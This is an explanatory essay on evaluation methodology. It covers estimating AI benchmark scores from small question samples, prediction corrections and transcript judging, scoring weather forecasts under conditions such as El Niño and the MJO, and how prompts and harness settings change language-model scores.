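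Both studies use a harsh test. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a fifth of the models lie between the strongest reference model and the weakest target, whereas a new model often beats the previous best by only a few points. Their results for the image-recognition test ImageNet suggest that the error grows as targets get further above the reference models. When no reference model scored above 80%, the regression still worked for targets similar to the reference models but became much less accurate for better ones. Even with no gap between reference models and targets, in the last column of Bowyer and colleagues' results, mRMR++ had more than twice the error of a plain random sample.

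### Correcting the predictions with the new model's own answers

Only one method that Zhang and colleagues tested, the *augmented inverse propensity estimator*, beat the plain average on stronger models. This estimator is a standard statistical tool for missing data, and its error was smaller than the plain average's on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

The evaluator draws *n* of the *N* questions at random and runs the target model on them. She also predicts the target's result on every question in the test, using the reference models' results on that question. Zhang and colleagues' formula can be written as

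estimate = *S* + ((*N* − *n*) / *N*) × (*G*(rest) − *G*(sample))

*S* is the target's actual score on the sample, *G*(sample) is its average predicted score on the same questions, and *G*(rest) is its average predicted score on the remaining questions. If the sample is easier than the rest of the test, *G*(rest) is lower than *G*(sample), and the formula lowers the estimate.

The average prediction for the whole test is

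*G*(all) = (*n*/*N*) × *G*(sample) + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × *G*(rest)

Substituting this into the first formula gives a simpler version:

estimate = *G*(all) + (*S* − *G*(sample))

The estimate is the average prediction for the whole test plus the amount by which the target model beat its predictions on the sample.

For example, suppose a test has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. Judging by older models, the evaluator predicts that a new model will solve 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, so *G*(all) is 62%. In fact, it can solve 95% and 40%, for a true score of 73%. She samples 50 questions and happens to draw 35 easy ones and 15 hard ones. The model solves 33 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones, so *S* is 78%. The prediction for those 50 questions was 69%. Her estimate is

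62% + (78% − 69%) = 71%

This is closer to the truth than the plain sample average of 78%, which is too high because the sample was too easy. It is also closer than the predictions alone, which are too low because they underestimate the model's success rate on hard questions by half.

The estimator holds up because bad predictions cancel out. Across all the random samples she could have drawn, *S* averages the true score, and *G*(sample) averages *G*(all). If she made the predictions beforehand, the estimate therefore averages

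*G*(all) + true score − *G*(all) = true score

This is true however bad the predictions are. Zhang and colleagues fit the predictions to the new model's answers on the same sample, so the cancellation isn't exact, but the estimator is still *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true score as the sample grows. Fitting to the new model's answers also has an advantage over the ordinary regression, which is fitted to the reference models and assumes that the new model's sample results relate to its full score in the same way. The estimator's regression shows which questions the new model tends to solve.

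The name comes from a third way of writing the formula:

estimate = (1/*N*) × [sum of all *N* predictions + sum over the sample of (result − prediction) / (*n*/*N*)]

Each question had a probability of *n*/*N* of being sampled, called its *propensity*. Dividing by the propensity makes each sampled question count as *N*/*n* questions. The evaluator knows the propensity because she drew the sample herself. *PPI++* (2023) discusses the same estimator as a way to combine machine-learning predictions with a known share of real measurements. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the idea to the theory of double sampling from nearly a century ago, in which researchers take an easy measurement of many cases and a harder one of only some of them. Here, the older models' results are the easy measurement, and the new model's results are the harder one.

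Good predictions still matter, because they determine how much the estimator improves on a plain average. If the predictions have a correlation of *ρ* with the target's actual results and are on the right scale, the typical error shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − *ρ*²)

A correlation of 0.72 would reduce the error by about 30%, and one of 0.49 by about 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured these same reductions for similar models and stronger models, respectively. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was only 2%, although the advantage lasted longer on large tests.

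A larger random sample may therefore be just as good. Zhang and colleagues report that a random sample with twice as many questions beats every other method, even among similar models. Their averages for similar models don't quite support this, since the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions and the regression had 2.9 with 50. The claim is clearly right for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 gave 4.0. On ImageNet, the augmented estimator with 50 images did better on average than a plain sample of 100, but worse for the target models whose successes and failures least resembled those of the reference models.

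The estimator works only if every question has some chance of being drawn. If a subset rule drops all the questions that older models failed, those questions have a propensity of zero, and there are no results on them to calculate a correction from. For them, the evaluator would have only her predictions, which come from the models that failed them.

### New families and close rankings

Bowyer and colleagues designed their method for jobs such as tracking a model during training or comparing many settings of an ordinary model, where earlier results cover the range of scores the evaluator expects. They don't recommend it for the newest and strongest models. A developer may run dozens of tests on every saved version of a model, so the method saves a lot of testing in the jobs it was designed for.

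They also tested whether the method still works when the target is a different kind of model from the reference models. In each of five runs, they left one family, such as Google's models or Meta's Llama models, out of the reference models and used it as the target. The error of mRMR++ barely changed, rising from 1.90 to 1.92 points, while the error of anchor points rose from 4.5 to 5.4.

This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on data from a model's close relatives. The reference models in this test still covered the whole range of scores, so the new family was probably not much stronger than they were. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that a regression on right and wrong answers predicts scores well for models from a new developer but poorly for models that score outside the range it was fitted on.

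Even inside that range, evaluators have trouble telling which of two models is better from a very small test. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores on a full test must be for a small test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They chose reference and target models at random, so the targets were no stronger than the reference models on average.

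With ten questions, no method could reliably separate models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, or less than 3.5 points apart on the harder MMLU-Pro. Anchor points did best. On MMLU, an item-response method needed a gap of 12.5 points, and a random sample needed 20. With about 250 questions, every method could separate models 2 points apart, and random sampling did about as well as the others.

Anchor points stopped improving as the subset grew. With 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of its groups contained just one question, while the largest tenth contained half the test. A few anchors therefore represented a great many questions.

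Models being compared often have close scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points, but 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs had a smaller gap.

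Clever selection therefore seems most useful when the evaluator can ask only a handful of questions and wants a rough estimate of the ability of a model that resembles earlier ones. If she can ask 250, a random sample ranks models about as well, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the new model being like the old ones.

### Predicting whole tests from other tests

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, make a more optimistic case. They skip whole tests instead of single questions. From public sources, they compiled the scores of 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores filled in. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern. In two-number models of this kind, a missing score is roughly

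logit(score) = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

Here the *u*s belong to the model and the *v*s to the benchmark. The logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points from its scores on five benchmarks, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. A cheaper set of five gave a median error of 4.55. They chose both sets using the current table of scores, so these errors may be slightly too low. In a more demanding test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using five of each model's own scores and a table of results from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points.

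This is much better than the 11 to 14 points of the regressions on stronger models. One likely reason is that the inputs are scores on whole tests. If a new model solves questions that every older model failed, its score on that test goes up, whereas a regression on single questions would give those successes no weight. A hard test also leaves more room for a stronger model to score above older ones. Some of the 27 models may also have been easy cases, since not every new release is stronger than all earlier models.

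The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are, since half the errors are larger than it. A prediction that is off by 4.83 points can still help a developer decide whether a test is worth running, which is how Zeng and Papailiopoulos expect people to use their predictions. It can't show whether a model has set a record, since new records on SWE-bench Verified, for example, are often less than a point above the old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that public scores come from different test set-ups, and that a predicted score can't show where a model fails or how it handles new kinds of data.

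Their method can miss an ability that appears suddenly in a new model and affects only one benchmark, because it estimates the two numbers from the model's other scores. The evaluator would have to run that benchmark to find the ability.

### Reading ability from solved tasks

All these methods use only whether an answer was right. This gives almost no information about the best models once a test is *saturated*, meaning that they solve nearly all of it. But a model's *transcript*, the record of its reasoning, messages and use of tools, may still show how well it solved a task.

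*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts can be used to predict how a model would do on harder tasks. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used seven or eight models from one half-year as reference models for eight targets from the next. They applied another record rule, calling a task saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. They predicted each target's ability using only correct solutions to the saturated tasks, and measured its true ability with item response theory on the other tasks, which at least one of the three had failed.

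Their most successful method was *pairwise judging*. They showed another language model, the judge, two correct solutions to the same task and asked which came from the more capable model. They asked twice, with the order reversed, because judges can favour whichever solution comes first. They then converted the judge's choices into an ability estimate:

target's ability = reference model's ability + (log odds that the target wins) / *k*

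The constant *k* measures how strongly the judge's choices respond to a real difference in ability. The researchers estimated it by comparing reference models with each other. Suppose a target wins 74 of 100 comparisons. We add one win and one loss, because the log odds would otherwise be infinite for a model that won or lost every comparison. The log odds are then log(75/27), or 1.02. If *k* is 1, the target is about one unit more able than the reference model. On a typical task where the reference model has an even chance of success, one extra unit of ability raises that chance to 73%.

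The final estimate averages over many such comparisons. For 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The mean squared error was 1.01 when a judge scored each solution separately, and 0.86 when the researchers used simple features of the transcripts, such as length and the number of tool calls.

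The baseline was easy to beat, though, because it gave every target the average ability of the reference models, which amounts to assuming no progress in six months. An evaluator who added the usual half-year's improvement would probably have done better. The 5.3-fold reduction shows that the transcripts contain information about ability, but it overstates how much they add to an informed guess.

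The gains were largest for coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and for cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In both areas, models work through many steps with tools, so two successful attempts can look very different. Results for science and mathematics went back further and varied much more. These are the squared errors:

| Target models from | Science: baseline | Science: pairwise judging | Maths: baseline | Maths: pairwise judging |
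|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In four of the ten cases, pairwise judging was no better than the baseline. The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when the targets included the study's first *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The method underestimated these five models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length and style of the transcripts can explain only part of the error.

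An evaluator who relied on this method in early 2025 would have missed much of a large jump in mathematical ability. At that point, the judge and all the reference models predated the jump. The researchers had calibrated the method on how older models' solutions reflected their ability, and the new models didn't follow the same pattern.

Greater strength alone seems to have been less of a problem. The error of pairwise judging didn't grow as targets moved further above the best reference model, although the errors of the other transcript methods did. This is roughly the opposite of the result for mRMR, which worked on new model families but not on higher scores. For the first reasoning models, it is hard to tell the effect of novelty from the effect of strength, because they were both a new kind of model and much better at mathematics.

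Older reference models also made the predictions worse. For science in early 2026, the error was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023.

In one of the study's examples, two models correctly answered a physics question about the energy levels of a quantum system. The weaker model relied on a well-known result, while the stronger one derived it. The judge preferred the stronger model both times and praised its rigour, but missed a mistake in the derivation. The judge chose correctly, but more because the answer included a derivation than because the derivation was good. Developers could train a weaker model to write this way, and a strong model that answers briefly might look weak. More comparisons wouldn't fix a bias like this, and in at least one case the predictions got worse as the researchers added tasks.

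The results also depend on which tasks count as saturated. Requiring only the three best reference models to succeed keeps some tasks that weaker models fail. When the researchers kept only tasks that all the reference and target models solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. The ratio was 0.19 in coding but 1.18 in science, where pairwise judging did worse than the baseline. The stricter rule also changes the set of harder tasks used to measure true ability, so these figures don't isolate how much information the easy tasks contain.

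Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, which is cheap compared with writing a new benchmark. It also beat the baseline in coding for six models whose developers hide the models' reasoning, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore seems most useful when a model has solved nearly every available task and nobody has written harder ones yet. If harder tasks exist, as they did in this study, the evaluator can run the new model on a random sample of them and get an estimate that doesn't depend on how older models behaved.

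## Scoring forecasts by the conditions in which they were made

A forecaster can be no better than guessing on most occasions and good on a few. Her average will look poor, and a record rule based on that average will discard her good forecasts along with the rest. The strong El Niño winter of 1997–98, when Environment Canada's forecasts succeeded, may have been one of those few occasions, but one winter is too little evidence to tell. To find out, an evaluator can group the forecasts by something the forecaster knew at the time, such as the season or the state of the ocean, and score each group separately. Each group's score is a *conditional score*.

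### Skill on one occasion in ten

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts 1,000 times whether the temperature will be above, near or below normal. A guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. Before each season, she marks the forecast as promising if the ocean is in a certain state. She marks 100 of the 1,000 forecasts.

| Forecasts | Right | Share right | Heidke score | Test statistic |
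|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 350 | 35.0% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 marked | 55 | 55.0% | 32.5 | 4.6 |
| 900 unmarked | 295 | 32.8% | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which she beat guessing:

*z* = (share right − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / *n*)

This ratio is 0.0167/0.0149, or 1.1, for all the forecasts and 0.217/0.047, or 4.6, for the marked ones. Luck alone produces a value above 1.64 about 5% of the time, so the full record gives no good reason to think she has any skill, while the marked forecasts give a very strong one. A map that greys out everything at or below 40% would always show her region in grey, even on the occasions when she is right more than half the time.

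A longer record wouldn't solve this. With 10,000 forecasts and the same 35%, the statistic would rise to 3.5. The evaluator would know that the forecaster had a little skill, but not that nearly all of it came from one forecast in ten.

The overall Heidke score is just the average of the two groups, weighted by size: 0.1 × 32.5 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 2.5. With most other skill scores, the size of a group isn't the only thing that matters. Richling, Grieger and Rust, in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, show that for errors such as the mean squared error

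overall skill = sum over groups of (share of cases) × (group's skill) × (baseline's error in group / baseline's error overall)

In one of their invented cases, two groups are equally large, but the baseline's average error is 0.26 in the first and 2.70 in the second. The forecaster's skill scores are 0.15 and 0.08, and her overall skill is 0.09. If she halves her errors in the first group, her skill there rises to 0.58, but her overall skill rises only to 0.13. If she halves them in the second group instead, her overall skill rises to 0.51. An average can therefore hide a large improvement in half of all forecasts if those were already the easy ones.

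Richling and colleagues also give a real example from a German system that forecasts temperatures years ahead. In one part of the North Atlantic, its high-resolution version was no better overall than the low-resolution one, but it did better when forecasts began in a neutral phase of the Atlantic's slow temperature cycle.

### How strong the evidence is

The statistic of 4.6 is valid only if the 100 marked forecasts are independent, which weather forecasts often aren't. Suppose they came from ten episodes of ten daily forecasts each, and the forecasts within an episode were either all right or all wrong. The evaluator would effectively have ten cases, and the statistic would fall to 4.6/√10, or about 1.5, which is no longer convincing.

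She may also have tried several conditions before finding this one, and the best of them could have passed a 5% test by luck, as DelSole's useless predictors often did. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of conditions. For 20 conditions, each must pass at 0.25%, which raises the threshold for *z* from 1.64 to 2.81. With 100 marked cases, the forecaster would need 47 correct answers instead of 42, and she has 55.

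Weather studies often test far more than 20 conditions. *Improving the Predictability of the Madden-Julian Oscillation at Subseasonal Scales* (2025) reports scores for nine states of a tropical weather pattern at each of 40 lead times, and marks the results that pass a 5% significance test. A forecast with no skill would still pass about 18 of these 360 tests. Luck can't easily explain the main result, because the good scores cluster in the first 12 days, as they should if the skill is real. But an isolated good score at 30 days would be little evidence of skill.

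Bonferroni is too strict when conditions overlap, because neighbouring ones tend to pass or fail together. A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those that pass. The evaluator ranks the *m* results from strongest to weakest and finds the last one whose probability under luck alone is no more than 5% × rank/*m*. She accepts that result and all the stronger ones. This is a reasonable way to choose conditions for further study, but she should expect some of them to fail later.

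### Forecasts of opportunity

Meteorologists use conditional scores mostly for *subseasonal* forecasts, which look roughly two weeks to two months ahead. At that range, knowing today's weather helps little, but slower parts of the climate can still push the weather in a predictable direction. *Windows of Opportunity for Skillful Forecasts Subseasonal to Seasonal and Beyond* (Mariotti, Baggett and colleagues, 2020) argues that forecasters should look for the times when this happens. It suggests that re-evaluating forecasts this way may reveal value in some that were previously discarded as useless.

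Two of the best-known sources of such opportunities are in the tropics. El Niño is an unusual warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that lasts for months and shifts weather patterns around the world, and La Niña is its cool counterpart. The Madden-Julian oscillation, or MJO, is a large area of cloud and rain that moves east along the equator over 30 to 60 days. Forecasters divide its path into eight phases.

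Johnson, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Skillful Wintertime North American Temperature Forecasts out to 4 Weeks*, tested how well these two patterns predict winter temperatures in North America. They used only the state of El Niño, the phase of the MJO and the long-term warming trend to forecast temperatures for December to March from 1980 to 2010, and calculated each year's forecasts from the other years' data.

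Averaged over all days and places, the scores were modest. They were higher when the MJO was active during El Niño or La Niña, and stayed statistically significant up to six weeks ahead. Johnson and colleagues concluded that useful forecasts three or four weeks ahead may be possible after three or four of the eight MJO phases, which together cover about 25–30% of winter days.

Four weeks after phase 7, the simple method's highest Heidke scores were 15 to 25, mostly in the eastern United States, which means that 43–50% of those forecasts were right. A leading physics-based model averaged about 2 or 3 at that range, or around 35% right, over all places and winter days. Because the simple method's scores come from only the best places after one phase, they don't show that it beats the model in the same conditions.

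Johnson and colleagues warn that their peak scores probably overstate the true skill, even though they tested each year separately. They picked some of their examples from the parts of a chart where the scores were highest. But earlier studies had already singled out phases 3 and 7 and given a physical reason for them, so the choice of those phases wasn't arbitrary. Johnson and colleagues also kept consecutive days together when they shuffled the data for their significance test, which reduces the problem of counting one long episode as many independent cases.

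They also tried splitting the record into all 27 combinations of nine MJO states and three El Niño states, but the forecasts got worse because each group contained too few cases. Estimating the two effects separately and adding them worked better. Finer conditions may describe the atmosphere more accurately, but they leave the evaluator with less data for each condition.

### Letting the forecast predict its own skill

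An evaluator can select forecasts using the forecasting model's own estimate of how strong the predictable signal is, instead of choosing one climate pattern. Breeden, Albers and Hoell (2022) did this in *Subseasonal precipitation forecasts of opportunity over central southwest Asia*, for a region that includes Afghanistan, Iran and Pakistan. They built a statistical model of how sea temperatures, tropical cloud, winds, rainfall and local temperatures tend to change together, and used it to forecast January-to-March rainfall from 1982 to 2020.

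If *S*² is the ratio of predictable signal to unpredictable noise, the expected correlation between a perfect version of the forecast and the actual rainfall is

*ρ* = *S* / √(*S*² + 1)

When the signal is as strong as the noise, *ρ* is 0.71, and it falls to 0.30 when the signal is a tenth as strong. The model can calculate *ρ* before anyone knows the outcome. Breeden and colleagues counted the 20% of forecasts with the highest expected skill as forecasts of opportunity.

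At lead times of two to four weeks, these forecasts matched the actual rainfall pattern better than the 20% with the lowest expected skill. By week five, the typical scores of the two groups were indistinguishable, though the best forecasts in the first group were still better. Picking the 20% of dates with the strongest El Niño or La Niña, or the strongest MJO, worked less well for forecasts of weeks three and four. In most places, forecasts from those dates were indistinguishable in skill from the rest.

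A strong El Niño still made opportunities for forecasting weeks three and four more common. They occurred on 117 of 269 days, about 2.2 times the usual rate. A day counted as an opportunity if the model's expected skill was high, whether or not the forecast proved accurate. The 269 days came from only a few winters, so they amount to far fewer than 269 independent cases. Some of the lowest expected skill occurred in early February 2016, during a strong El Niño, perhaps because other patterns were cancelling out its effect.

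Breeden and colleagues scored each forecast on data that they had left out when fitting the model. But they had tried many combinations of variables and regions and kept the one that gave the best rainfall forecasts during the opportunities. Their scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, for the same reason as the scores of DelSole's cross-validated monsoon forecasts. The 20% cut-off seems less of a concern, because they found similar differences with cut-offs from 10% to 25%.

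### More hits and more false alarms

Specq and Batté (2022) report less encouraging results in *Do subseasonal forecasts take advantage of windows of opportunity*. They distinguish a *climatological window*, when a pattern such as the MJO makes an event more likely, from a *model window*, when forecasts of that event improve. They examined whether climatological windows lead to model windows in 20 years of hindcasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 1,040 start dates between November and April.

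They looked at weeks of heavy tropical rain, defined as the wettest 20% at each place. For forecasts made in each phase of the MJO, they calculated the hit rate, which is the share of wet weeks that the model forecast, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of other weeks for which it wrongly forecast heavy rain. The *Peirce skill score* is the difference:

Peirce score = hit rate − false alarm rate

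An invented example shows why both rates matter. In 100 ordinary weeks, 20 are very wet. The model forecasts 8 of these and gives 16 false alarms in the other 80 weeks, so its Peirce score is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. In 100 weeks after a certain MJO phase, 30 are very wet. The model forecasts 18 of these and gives 28 false alarms in the other 70 weeks. Its hit rate rises from 40% to 60%, but its false alarm rate also rises, from 20% to 40%, so its Peirce score is still 0.20. The model forecasts very wet weeks more often when they are more likely, but it is no better at distinguishing them from other weeks.

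Specq and Batté found that in Uganda, after phases 8 and 1, the forecasts had more hits but too many false alarms. In Samoa, after phases 4 and 5, the Peirce score improved along with the hits. The European forecasts turned climatological windows into real skill only in a few small areas. According to *Do subseasonal forecasts take advantage of Madden–Julian oscillation windows of opportunity?* (2022), the published version of the study, these areas were mostly in the western Pacific and Africa by the second week. Elsewhere, the model put the MJO's effects in the wrong place, lost the signal or gave too many false alarms.

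This result conflicts with Johnson and colleagues' less than it seems to. They tested whether someone who knows the state of El Niño and the MJO can beat a guess. Specq and Batté tested whether a weather model gets better at separating wet weeks from other weeks once the MJO has changed the odds, which is harder. A forecaster who predicts heavy rain every week during a window scores zero on Specq and Batté's measure, even if knowing about the window is useful to a farmer. The two studies also cover different weather and different regions. *MJO Influence on Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction in the Northern Hemisphere Extratropics* (2023) found significantly higher skill in predicting large-scale weather patterns outside the tropics three to four weeks ahead when the MJO was active.

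Windows therefore exist, but an evaluator can't assume that a model performs better whenever the climate is in a favorable state. She has to score the model in those conditions and include its false alarms in the score.

### A test for conditional skill

Economists face a similar problem when one forecasting method is better in recessions and another in booms. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a way to test for this. Let *d* be the amount by which one method beats another on a given forecast. The usual test checks whether *d* is zero on average. Giacomini and White's null hypothesis is stronger:

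expected value of *d*, given everything known when the forecast is made = 0

In other words, nothing we know today helps us predict which method will do better next time. The evaluator can't test everything, so they choose a few pieces of information, such as whether the economy is in recession or the MJO is active.

If she divides the forecasts into groups that don't overlap, the version of their test for forecasts one step ahead simplifies to

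*T* = sum over groups of (sum of *d*)² / (sum of *d*²)

In the example of the 1,000 forecasts, we can compare each forecast's score with the expected score of a guess, so *d* is 2/3 for a correct forecast and −1/3 for a wrong one. If all the forecasts form one group, *T* is 1.2, well below the 5% threshold of 3.84. If the marked and unmarked forecasts form separate groups, they contribute 15.9 and 0.1, for a total of 16.1. This is above the two-group threshold of 5.99, so the test detects skill that was not apparent in the average.

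Giacomini and White's 2003 working paper turns this into a rule for choosing a forecast. The evaluator estimates how *d* depends on the condition, then uses the method she expects to do better today. Here, she would use the forecaster's prediction when it is marked and the long-run odds when it isn't.

The result depends on which conditions the evaluator chooses. The test may find nothing if she leaves out the condition that matters. Adding many irrelevant conditions dilutes the relevant one and raises the threshold, which reaches 31.4 with 20 groups. A high *T* also doesn't prove that skill depends on the condition, because a method that is always better will produce one. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which applied the test to machine-learning estimates of Singapore's economic growth, reports statistics of about 21 to 29. These firmly reject equal accuracy but don't by themselves identify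 a window. To check for a window in the example, the evaluator should compare the marked and unmarked forecasts directly, which gives a *z* of 4.4.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues on theoretical grounds that the null hypothesis can't be true when forecasters keep re-estimating their models from a moving window of recent data, as Giacomini and White assume they do. Giacomini and White's own working paper helps to explain why. With squared errors, two different forecasts have the same expected accuracy only if the best possible forecast lies exactly halfway between them, and this would have to be true every time, even as both forecasts change.

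An evaluator can still ask the narrower question of whether the average advantage within each group is zero. But the simple formula for *T* assumes the stronger hypothesis, which rules out correlation between successive values of *d*, so she should use a version that allows for it.

### Choosing a valid condition

No test can make up for a badly chosen condition. The forecaster must know the condition when she issues the forecast, because otherwise the evaluator is applying an outcome rule. It is easy to mix such a condition with an outcome rule, as Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections*. They trained neural networks to predict which of four weather patterns would prevail over Europe and the North Atlantic up to six weeks ahead. To study forecasts of opportunity, they selected the networks' most confident forecasts and then kept only the correct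 ones.

This may be reasonable for their purpose of finding out what the atmosphere looked like before successful forecasts. But an evaluator can't use those forecasts to measure how often a confident network is right, because they were selected for being correct. The evaluator would have to keep the confident mistakes as well. *AI-informed model-analogs for understanding subseasonal-to-seasonal jet stream and North American temperature predictability* (2025) mentions another sign that forecasters can see in advance, which is close agreement among the members of a well-calibrated ensemble.

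The evaluator should also name the condition before she looks at the scores. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) started from the scores in *To Identify the Forecast Skill Windows of MJO*. They searched hindcasts from 1993 to 2020 for periods when most models had predicted the MJO well, and found 15. A search like this is a good source of ideas about what makes the MJO predictable, but the high scores in those 15 periods aren't evidence for any of these ideas, because the periods were selected for their high scores.

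Finally, she needs to confirm the result on new data, which can take years. If the forecaster in the example is right in 55% of marked cases, about 43 new ones would give her a 90% chance of passing an ordinary test at the 5% significance level. Since she marks one forecast in ten, she would have to make around 430 new forecasts, which would take more than eight years at one a week. If luck inflated the original figure and her true rate is 45%, she would need about 147 marked cases, which would take 28 years. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that small samples are especially a problem for rare events.

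### AI weather models

Recent tests of AI models at this range mostly measure how well they forecast the MJO itself, not whether their forecasts of temperature or rainfall improve when the MJO is active. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) compared models over 38 years and found that the AI model FourCastNetV2 predicted the MJO best, ahead of an Australian physics-based system. A record that long contains many MJO events, but it almost certainly includes years the AI models were trained on.

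Some studies divide their results by condition. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports that using AI to correct the MJO forecasts of three physics-based models improved them regardless of season or starting phase. If that holds up, the correction is useful all year, and an evaluator wouldn't need to restrict it to a window.

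Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, tested an AI model from the European Centre on 2007 to 2011, years left out of its training. Its forecasts of the MJO's cloud patterns stayed useful for 33 days, compared with 25 for the Centre's physics-based model, though the difference was smaller for an index that also includes winds. They warn that five years contain few independent MJO events. They chose this period partly because it included a strong La Niña, an El Niño and several *sudden stratospheric warmings*, in which the winds high above the Arctic break down, often bringing cold weather to northern Europe weeks later. Average skill may have been higher then than in ordinary years.

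For one of these warmings, in January 2009, half of the AI model's ensemble members predicted the breakdown from 13 January, while none of the physics-based model's did. But the five years included only four warmings, which Schloer and colleagues considered too few for robust conclusions, so they also studied the warmings in the forecasts, whether or not they actually happened. The AI model produced 112 and the physics-based model 98, and about half of each model's warmings strongly affected the weather below.

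The AI model uses about 200 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based one, so the Centre could easily produce thousands more simulated warmings. These would show more precisely how the model behaves after a warming. But evaluators would still have only four real warmings from those years to check whether its forecasts are more accurate after a warming.

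## Scoring a language model under different prompts, tools and training

An evaluator of a language model chooses most of the conditions in which it works, whereas nobody can choose whether a winter has an El Niño. She writes the prompt, decides which tools the model may use and how much it can remember, and may give it extra training. *Elicitation* means making choices like these to bring out what the model can do. The *harness* is the software part of elicitation. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages its memory.

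A score therefore depends on both the model and its elicitation, so a task that looks out of reach under one set-up may be easy under another. If an evaluator uses a record rule to drop the tasks that earlier models failed, her selection also depends on the prompts and tools those models were given.

### Asking for the steps as well as the answer

The best-known early example is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) selected the tasks from a larger benchmark in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. In one kind of task, the model must work out who is holding which object after a series of swaps. Earlier evaluators had asked for the answer straight away. Suzgun and colleagues added worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, a technique called *chain-of-thought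 prompting*. With these prompts, Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

Writing out the steps helps because a model produces its text one piece at a time, with a limited amount of computation for each piece. To name the final holder immediately, it must follow all the swaps without writing down any intermediate results. If it first writes down who holds what after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time from the last result.

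An evaluator who dropped every task on which models trailed people would have dropped all 23 and missed that Codex could beat the human average on most of them with a different prompt. The same prompting technique took PaLM past that average on seven fewer tasks, so the right prompt for one model may do much less for another.

The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. By 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on many of its tasks, and Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

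### Two settings in a puzzle game

A much larger effect appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The model sees a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, and must work out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to finish each level. It gets credit only for levels it completes, and less if it uses more actions than a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has released 25 of the games and takes its official scores from a "semi-private" set.

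ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives May scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A rule that scored models only where earlier results were good would have excluded nearly all of the benchmark that month. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its developers were puzzled that the score was so low, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

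OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

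OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. It kept the reasoning from one turn to the next and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

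The 38.3% isn't directly comparable with official scores, because the public games are easier. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the 38.3% fell in the same proportion, it would be about 22%, which is below the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in ARC Prize's *Results*.

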